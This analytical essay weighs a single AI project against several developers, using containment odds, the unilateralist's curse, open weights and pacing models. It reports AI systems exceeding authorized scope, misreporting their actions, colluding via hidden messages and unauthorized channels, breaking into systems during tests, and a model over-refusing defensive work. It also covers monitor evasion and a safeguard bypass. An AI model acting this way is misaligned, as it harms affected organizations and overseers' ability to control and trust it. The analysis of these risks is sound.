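If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of failure (p), defenders must contain about 80 percent of failures (d) to bring the total risk down to 5 percent, the same as the risk from one developer with no containment. Five developers fail about five times as often as one, so defenders can let through only about one failure in five.

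That comparison overstates the single project's risk, because others would sometimes contain its failures too. If they contained half of those failures, its risk would be 2.5 percent, and five developers would match it only if d were about 90 percent for them. If others contained 80 percent of the single project's failures, the five would need a d of about 96 percent. Several developers can therefore be as safe as one only if containment works much better when there are several.

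If it works equally well either way, five developers are always between four and five times as dangerous as one in this example, but the difference in absolute risk shrinks:

| Share of failures contained | Risk from one developer | Risk from five developers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 22.6% | 17.6 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 9.4 |
| 80% | 1% | 4.9% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
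| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.2 |

At 99 percent containment, four extra developers add only a fifth of a percentage point to the risk. The urn argument's arithmetic would still be correct, but almost any other effect of merging, good or bad, could outweigh an increase that small.

Containment might work better with several developers. If an AI escapes from a country's only project, the government may find that nobody else in the country has a system capable enough to help. With five developers, the other four may have one. However, this advantage has to be large to offset the added chances of failure. If others contain 90 percent of failures when there are five developers, a single project is at least as dangerous only if others contain no more than about half of its failures.

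The 2026 incidents give mixed evidence about d. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. In one of Anthropic's cases, another organization's automatic security measures ended the incident after about an hour, but by then it had affected 15 real systems. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organizations its models broke into, and neither had noticed. An AI trying to hide would presumably be harder to catch than these models, which were only trying to complete a test.

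The share that others can contain may also fall as AI improves. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Better defensive AI could prove this prediction wrong, but the prediction is still a reason not to assume that d will stay at its current level.

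### Would other AI systems stop a misaligned one?

Much of the hope for a high d depends on well-behaved AIs helping humans catch the others. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) examines whether AIs that do what their owners intend could contain one capable of taking over the world. It considers a patient AI that gains money and influence before it attacks, and an impatient one that attacks early through weaknesses in existing systems. The impatient AI seems easier to contain, because it might attack despite poor odds if it expects its developer to replace it soon, and a failed attempt would warn everyone else.

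Defenders are at a basic disadvantage because a defensive AI has to obey the law. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. A police AI could act more widely, but only after a crime and within its own country. A misaligned AI can steal money, break into data centers and blackmail people anywhere. Defenders also have advantages, such as legal access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities. It isn't clear whether these advantages outweigh the legal limits.

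Barten and Martin recommend several overlapping layers of defense, so that one layer catches what another misses. In their invented example, a logistics AI passes its developer's alignment tests while concealing a misaligned goal. Independent monitors later notice its unusual network traffic and use of computing power, and people isolate it in time. The monitors succeed because they look at different things from the original tests, so they can catch what the tests missed. The example illustrates how containment could work, but it isn't evidence of how often it would.

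Defensive layers can fail if an attacker can go around them. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" holds that if an AI can win in any one domain sufficient for takeover, strength in the others won't save the defenders. This is true almost by definition, but it matters for estimating d. If defenders stop 99 percent of takeover attempts through computer networks but only 60 percent of those that use engineered pathogens, an AI that understands this will choose pathogens, so d is 60 percent, not the average of about 80. Five developers would then carry a risk of 9.6 percent and a single project 2 percent. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring offense at present and cybersecurity as moderately favoring it, though they call these ratings speculative. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

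Other AIs could also decline to help, or help the wrong side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when people want them to compete or to check one another. Pricing algorithms at German gas stations, for example, seem to have learned to keep prices high. The paper also reports an experiment in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while a third, equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do so. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked.

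Researchers told the model in that experiment to hide a message, so the result shows that models can collude, not that they would choose to. The Hugging Face case is closer to spontaneous cooperation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* recounts how OpenAI's agents communicated through unauthorized channels and collaborated with one another. Two different models took part, but both came from OpenAI, so the case doesn't show whether a Google system would join a misaligned OpenAI system or report it. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test their systems in isolation.

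AI defenders can fail together without colluding. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power many agents, which would share those models' weaknesses. They cite a study in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models, watching for correlated behavior and introducing updates gradually.

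When developers mostly share the same flaws, adding more of them therefore adds little danger and little protection. In the earlier example, each developer has a 4 percent chance of a flaw common to all five and about a 1 percent chance of a flaw of its own. Suppose the other developers' systems help to contain 90 percent of the separate failures but none of the shared ones, because they have the same flaw. Five developers then carry a risk of about 4.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for one developer whose failures nobody contains. Using different methods would help more than changing the number of developers.

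A single project is the arrangement most likely to produce defensive AIs that are all alike. If it used copies of its main model to monitor that model, one flaw could make both fail. It could train a separate monitor differently, but that would be expensive, and a merger might leave no independent team with the experience to do it.

The argument that each additional developer is another chance to produce a misaligned AI supports centralization only if attack has the advantage over defense when the attacker is a misaligned AI. Vaccines, patches and police that protect society from human attackers don't weaken this argument unless they also work against an escaped AI. If one misaligned system can overwhelm everyone else, each additional developer with flaws of its own adds to the danger, which is a serious reason to want fewer developers. If defenders can contain nearly all misaligned systems,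 whoever builds them, the extra risk from having several developers is too small to justify a single project.

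## Does a single decision point prevent dangerous releases?

A developer can build the system it intended and still do harm by misjudging what will happen once other people have it. If several developers reach a similar capability at about the same time, any one of them can release it, whatever the others think. This is an argument for having a single authority decide for all of them whether to release.

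*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one person was enough to do it, however many others decided against it. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and rabbits became the country's most reviled pests.

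The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that a winning bidder may have paid too much, because the winner is whoever valued the item most. Similarly, the most optimistic developer decides whether a dangerous capability is released.

### How honest mistakes add up

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, N actors each want to take an action only if it would do more good than harm. The action's true value, V, is unknown and is the same whoever acts. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent random error. If each actor has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the chance that at least one developer builds a misaligned AI.

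Suppose that five developers could each release a similar model, that its release would be worth −1 to the world, and that their estimates of this value have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five releases it is 58 percent, and with ten developers it would be 82 percent, even if none of them is greedy or in a hurry. The average of the five estimates would usually be about right, but whether the model is released depends only on the highest one.

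The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors. A release worth −3 would go ahead less than 1 percent of the time, because hardly anyone would misjudge it so badly. But if the original harm and the errors were both a hundred times larger, the chance would still be 58 percent. Developers have little experience with the worst outcomes, so their errors about those may well be large.

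The curse works in the other direction when every actor has a veto. Suppose a release would be worth +1 and needs the approval of all five developers. If each wrongly objects 16 percent of the time, at least one of them blocks the release 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. An AI authority that needed sign-off from five agencies could have the same problem, even if it looked like a single decision point from outside.

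### One decider or a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. If the five developers averaged their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall to about 0.45, and they would release the harmful model only 1.3 percent of the time. But people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and when the dispute is over whether to publish dangerous information, sharing it with the other actors may itself cause the harm. Rival companies also have commercial reasons to withhold their findings.

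Developers can also raise their own thresholds without talking to anyone. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than their estimate, because they know they will win only if everyone else's estimate is lower. A developer could likewise estimate what a release is worth assuming that all the others have decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centered on zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four developers followed this advice, the chance that any of them would make a release worth −1 would fall from 50 percent to 9 percent. They would also miss a release worth +1 about 6 percent of the time, up from almost never. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reliably reason this way, and developers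 would also have to know roughly how many others could act.

The last way is to defer to a rule, whatever one privately believes. The simplest rule in the paper is that the tallest person decides. This removes the bias, because one person chosen for an irrelevant reason is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. It is also, in effect, what a single project would do, and the tallest person can be wrong. A majority vote does better, as the same assumptions show:

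| Rule | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 doesn't go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One decider | 16% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| At least four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote of five people approves harmful releases and blocks good ones about a fifth as often as one decider does, because three people have to make the same mistake. Requiring four votes out of five for approval almost eliminates harmful releases and blocks good ones only slightly more often than one decider would, so it is the better rule if harmful releases matter more than blocked good ones.

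These figures somewhat overstate both the curse and voting's advantage over a single decider, because developers share many blind spots. If half the variance in their errors came from a source all five shared, such as the same faulty safety test, at least one of them would release the harmful model 41 percent of the time, and a majority would approve it 11 percent of the time. A single decider would still approve it 16 percent of the time.

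Shared interests do more damage. If every developer overestimates the value of a release by 1 because it expects to profit, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the five will release the harmful model. A majority will approve it half the time, and so would a single project with the same bias. A vote among people who all stand to gain from a release is a weak safeguard, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss letting those affected vote too. They also point out that if only those able to act could vote, anyone who decided early that a technology was a bad idea, and so never developed it, would be left out.

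A vote also has to bind the developers who lose it. If one developer ignores the result, the harmful release again goes ahead at least 16 percent of the time. Voluntary agreement sometimes works. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to hold off on recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its dangers, and they kept the agreement until a conference produced guidelines the following February. With billions of dollars at stake, AI developers would probably need someone to enforce the result. A panel with that power would be a release authority rather than a single project.

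A national authority can't bind other countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws may only recreate the problem between nations, because the country most in favor of an act will permit it. If three countries each had one project and made their own decisions, the harmful release would go ahead about 40 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since mavericks acting against their peers' views have started much of what people now call progress. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg did. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against the paper. One reply is that people remember the mavericks who were right. Another is that earlier societies punished dissent so heavily that the curse may have offset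 a bias against acting. I find the second reply more useful here because AI companies make money by releasing models, so the curse adds to an existing pressure to act.

### Open weights

The model best describes the release of open weights, because nobody can undo publication. Once one developer publishes, anyone who wants the capability can have it, so the others' restraint achieves very little. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw access. The curse also affects reversible acts like this, but more mildly. People waste effort undoing mistakes, and some harm occurs before anyone notices.

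A decision to block publication can also be reversed later if it proves wrong, unlike a decision to publish, so waiting is worthwhile whenever it brings better evidence. If six months of further testing halved every developer's typical error, the chance that at least one of the five would publish the harmful model would be 11 percent, compared with 16 percent for one decider without the extra tests.

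In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Ergocun, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, 2026), but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI signed within days, and the newsletter article *Cui Bono* puts the total at more than 270 companies within two weeks.

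The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

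An incident that same month supports them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards didn't recognize the work as defensive. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack. A ban on publishing open-weight models would have made GLM 5.2 unavailable for that defense.

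The case for open weights rests largely on the overall effect of open release, while the unilateralist's curse concerns the exceptions. If nine out of ten open models did more good than harm, the signatories would be right about open weights in general. But if each developer decided alone, there could still be a high chance that one of them would publish the tenth. In reply to the letter, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. A common test would make each developer's estimate of a model's effects more accurate, and it would apply even to the most optimistic developer.

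Neither side fits the model's assumption that everyone cares only about the common good. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and *Cui Bono* observes that Amodei's proposals also matched Anthropic's commercial position.

### Two decisions by OpenAI

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. On September 3 it gave a limited set of organizations access to the model, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

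In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, an actor either acts or doesn't. A limited release is an intermediate option that can reveal a misjudgment while few people have access and the developer can still withdraw the AI model. But a limited release of only a few days leaves little time to discover problems.

The decision also shows how far assessments of the same model can differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which compromise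 software that other people rely on. Both findings can be true, since the tests differed, and neither proves that the release was a mistake. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too optimistic about Astra, and the Institute could correct that without any authority over the release.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but decided against it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorized, without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had made it less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between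 safety and other qualities.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company can stop its own release in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence about the curse, because the flaw was specific to a model that only OpenAI could have released. The curse applies when several developers have a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, because OpenAI's restraint would not stop the others.

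Nobody can tell whether OpenAI was too cautious, because the harm an unreleased model would have done can't be observed. But the delay was short, and if holding back was a mistake, OpenAI could correct it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

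### When one authority decided

The US government's restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest recent example of a single authority overruling a developer. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

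The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, blocking Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers, and the order was too cautious.

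Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't give specific details of its concern, which makes the government's side hard to assess. The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, a drawback that remained after the government lifted the controls on June 30.

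The government reversed its decision, and access returned on July 1. It could restrict the model only because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Anthropic had published them on June 9, an order on June 12 would have come too late.

In this case, the government added a veto to Anthropic's judgment rather than replacing it. Under the assumptions used above, if a developer and a government must both approve, a release worth −1 goes ahead only 2.5 percent of the time, but one worth +1 fails to go ahead 29 percent of the time. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model. If the judge made an independent estimate, then among releases that a developer wanted, the government would halt 2.5 percent of good ones, compared with 16 percent if Commerce decided alone, but it would allow 29 percent of harmful ones instead of 16 percent.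 No arrangement of vetoes reduces both errors at once; doing that takes better evidence or more independent estimates.

A single authority's mistakes can also spread to every developer. If five developers decide separately and one is too cautious, customers still have four alternatives. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request during the Fable 5 dispute, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Critics also complained that the shutdown gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up, and no order from Washington could have stopped those developers from publishing.

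Anthropic still says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The dispute was therefore partly about how a single authority should decide. An authority that acts on one report without publishing its reasons benefits little from the estimates others could have given it.

### What better defense would change

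Better defense raises the true value of a release by reducing its harm. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 2 and harm worth 3, so it is worth −1 overall. If defenders halve the harm, the release becomes worth +0.5. Releasing the model is then the right decision, and the danger is that someone will wrongly block it.

If defenders make a smaller improvement, reducing the harm only from 3 to 2.5, the release is worth −0.5. Releasing is still a mistake, but a less obvious one, so the chance that at least one of five developers will do it rises from 58 percent to 84 percent. The expected loss still falls, from 0.58 to 0.42, because the net loss from a release is half as large. The statistical bias toward release remains, and better defense can make mistaken releases more common while making them less serious.

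The defense needed depends on the model. If people misuse open weights for crime, defenders have to hold off human attackers. If the model exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, they may also have to contain misaligned AI. No release decision would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing.

The argument from the unilateralist's curse depends partly on attackers having the advantage. When developers make independent errors in judging risk and any one of them can release a model alone, mistaken releases become more likely, however strong defenders are. But this is a reason for drastic measures only if a single mistaken release can do damage that defenders can't limit. Even then, it supports a binding joint decision about the most dangerous releases, especially of open weights, and developers can stay separate under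 such a rule.

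## Would a single project be better able to slow down or pause?

Refusing to release a model doesn't stop its developer from using it to build a more capable one. Some people therefore want to be able to halt development itself, and think a single project would find this easiest. Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing capability research so that safety work can catch up. The argument runs:

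1. Safety work is most valuable once AI can do AI research but before it is far beyond human control.
2. Competing developers can't stop at that point, because rivals would overtake whoever stopped.
3. A single project has no rivals in its own territory, so it could stop.
4. So frontier development should take place inside a single project.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports two reasons for the first premise, although people more often use them to argue for hurrying. Safety researchers need capable systems to study, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over, and capable systems can do some of the research themselves. Both are reasons to build such systems, but also to stay at that stage for a while. If AI lets safety researchers do ten months' work in one, a six-month pause gives them time for what would have been five years' work at the old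 pace. If development continues at full speed instead, the AI may soon be doing research that nobody can check.

Racing gives researchers less time to do safety work with the best available models. If it doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is the best available for half as long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop.

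### Spending a lead

A lead is how much time one developer or country is ahead of the next. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead and use the time for extra alignment work.

Suppose that one American company's AI takes over most of its AI research in January. A second American company will reach the same point in March, and a Chinese developer in October. If only the first company stops, its domestic rival will catch up in two months. A merged American project could stop for nine months before China caught up, or until July to keep a three-month lead. The merger would let the project use more of the lead over China by removing the domestic rival, but it wouldn't lengthen that lead. A law that made every American developer stop until July would have the same effect if someone enforced it.

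This timeline could easily go wrong. If Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February, most of the lead disappears. If the merger alarms China into speeding up, the Chinese developer may arrive in June instead of October. The American project may also misjudge how far ahead it is, since rivals don't publish everything they have.

A lead can also be used only once. When the Chinese developer reaches the dangerous stage, it has to decide whether to stop too. If it carries on, the American pause has delayed the danger by a few months, which helps only if researchers learned something useful in that time and the Chinese developer can use it. Rendall and colleagues point out that countries have a reason to share such knowledge, because no country gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive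 action links, which hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### Can two rivals slow down without merging?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when competing firms would choose to slow down. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold is the highest capability that people can handle safely with present knowledge and institutions. It rises at a constant speed g, which is lower than a racing firm's speed.

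There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, both face a hazard, as in Gan's model, and a disaster would permanently end their profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. It also continues during a pause, because existing models are still too capable. If the leader is three months of full-speed work above the threshold, and safety advances at half that speed, a pause has to last six months to remove the danger.

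Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they have gone slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they have gone far past it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm ahead chooses when to slow down and let the other catch up, so it has to give up its lead to get mutual restraint.

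Whether each strategy is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it, depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.9. If the unit of time is a year, the cutoffs are 10 and 20 percent a year:

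| Hazard per year | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Yes | No |
| 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 20% | No | Yes |

(When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.)

In this example, each firm's profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both firms race than if both pace. A hazard below 10 percent a year isn't worth avoiding, even if the firms could sign a binding contract. Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but a firm that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth to avoid a hazard of less than 20 percent. In another of the paper's examples from this middle region, a leader that slows until a rival that never slows catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. Above the upper cutoff,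 a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Two self-interested firms can therefore pace without merging if the hazard is high enough. Between the cutoffs, each firm can deter the other from breaking the arrangement by threatening to race forever afterward. This refutes the second premise as a general rule. But racing is also stable between the cutoffs, so firms that would prefer to pace may still race because each expects the other to. A merger would solve this problem, but so might anything else that changed those expectations.

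The low region is more troubling because the two firms in this example would race there despite a 9 percent chance of disaster every year. The extra profit is worth the risk to them, but the public, with much more to lose than profits, would presumably disagree. A merger wouldn't necessarily help, since a merged firm that still maximized profit might not stop either. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of the public's losses.

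The model is a limited guide to real developers because it has only two firms and assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever they do. Real developers, unlike the model's firms, can speed up safety work during a pause by moving researchers to it, which is the main reason to want a pause at the stage when AI can help with that work.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model a catastrophe costs every player the same, whoever causes it, so the cost cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Players therefore have no more reason to wait if the catastrophe would be worse, or if a smaller disaster has served as a warning. The two models lead to different conclusions mainly because of their assumptions about the rival. Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will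 deploy if they don't, so waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and respond to it.

Their result therefore depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose safety advances at half of racing speed and rivals learn of new capabilities six months late. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race for six months unnoticed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is high, pacing is stable however long the delay. In the middle region, it is stable only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is low, it is never stable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay.

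This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterward. When firms can react, knowing each other's capabilities lets them punish a breach. So openness about progress is probably helpful when developers have something like an agreement to enforce, and risky when they don't.

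### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry and government may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but they didn't ask for a pause or a merger.

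Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on September 12. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that their proposals depended on acting together. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles.

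OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that same month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

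The pause improved containment, but 11 days is too short for much alignment research. Outsiders also still had little way to judge OpenAI's safeguards. In an earlier review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified this when they published their findings. No rival seems to have paused alongside OpenAI, which later said that the pause set it back against competitors.

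Anthropic's delay was closer to what proponents of pacing have in mind. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a second, experimental measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable.

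Anthropic used the delay to move employees to teams working on safety, security and monitoring. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities had already joined, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

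OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours by publishing an essay, but it didn't announce a delay of its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Pachocki had made a similar proposal a week earlier. Under his plan, developers would commit to common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and wouldn't cross them until researchers could monitor AI better. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

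Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, warned in November that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and called for the industry to change course. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang never promised Meta would slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, though he had an interest in selling chips for new models.

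Competition law is another obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to develop more slowly as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A single project would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals to make an agreement with, but Congress could also solve it by exempting safety agreements.

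These events show that a frontier developer can stop for 11 days or six weeks while its rivals continue. Nobody has stopped for the six or nine months in the earlier timeline, and neither pause seems to have led a rival to stop training. That fits Gan's finding that one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms want to pace together but each is waiting for the others. But companies in the low region, which preferred to race but wanted credit for caution, might have acted similarly. We would need to see whether companies accept limits that slow them down to know which region they are in.

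### Would a foreign rival stop too?

A single American or Western project would still leave China outside. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in two countries' interest to stop developing superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses to make its system safe. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but carries a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model, losing to a country that keeps control of its system is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a harm C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction could be worse than winning is good.

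A country should pause once C is high enough. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these minimum values of C for one of their cases:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two evenly matched countries | 1.6 or more | 8.9 or more |
| Front-runner with a 90% chance of winning | Always | 1.0 or more |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 or more | 16.8 or more |

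(The chances of winning are for when both countries do the same thing.)

If two evenly matched countries both think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a joint pause is stable, but so is a race. To pause, they need to trust each other, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. If both think losing control would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does.

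A large lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If C is 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The pause is still worthwhile in this model, because the overall chance of losing control is about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. But a single project that built a large lead to pause safely would also give its rival a stronger reason to use the pause to catch up.

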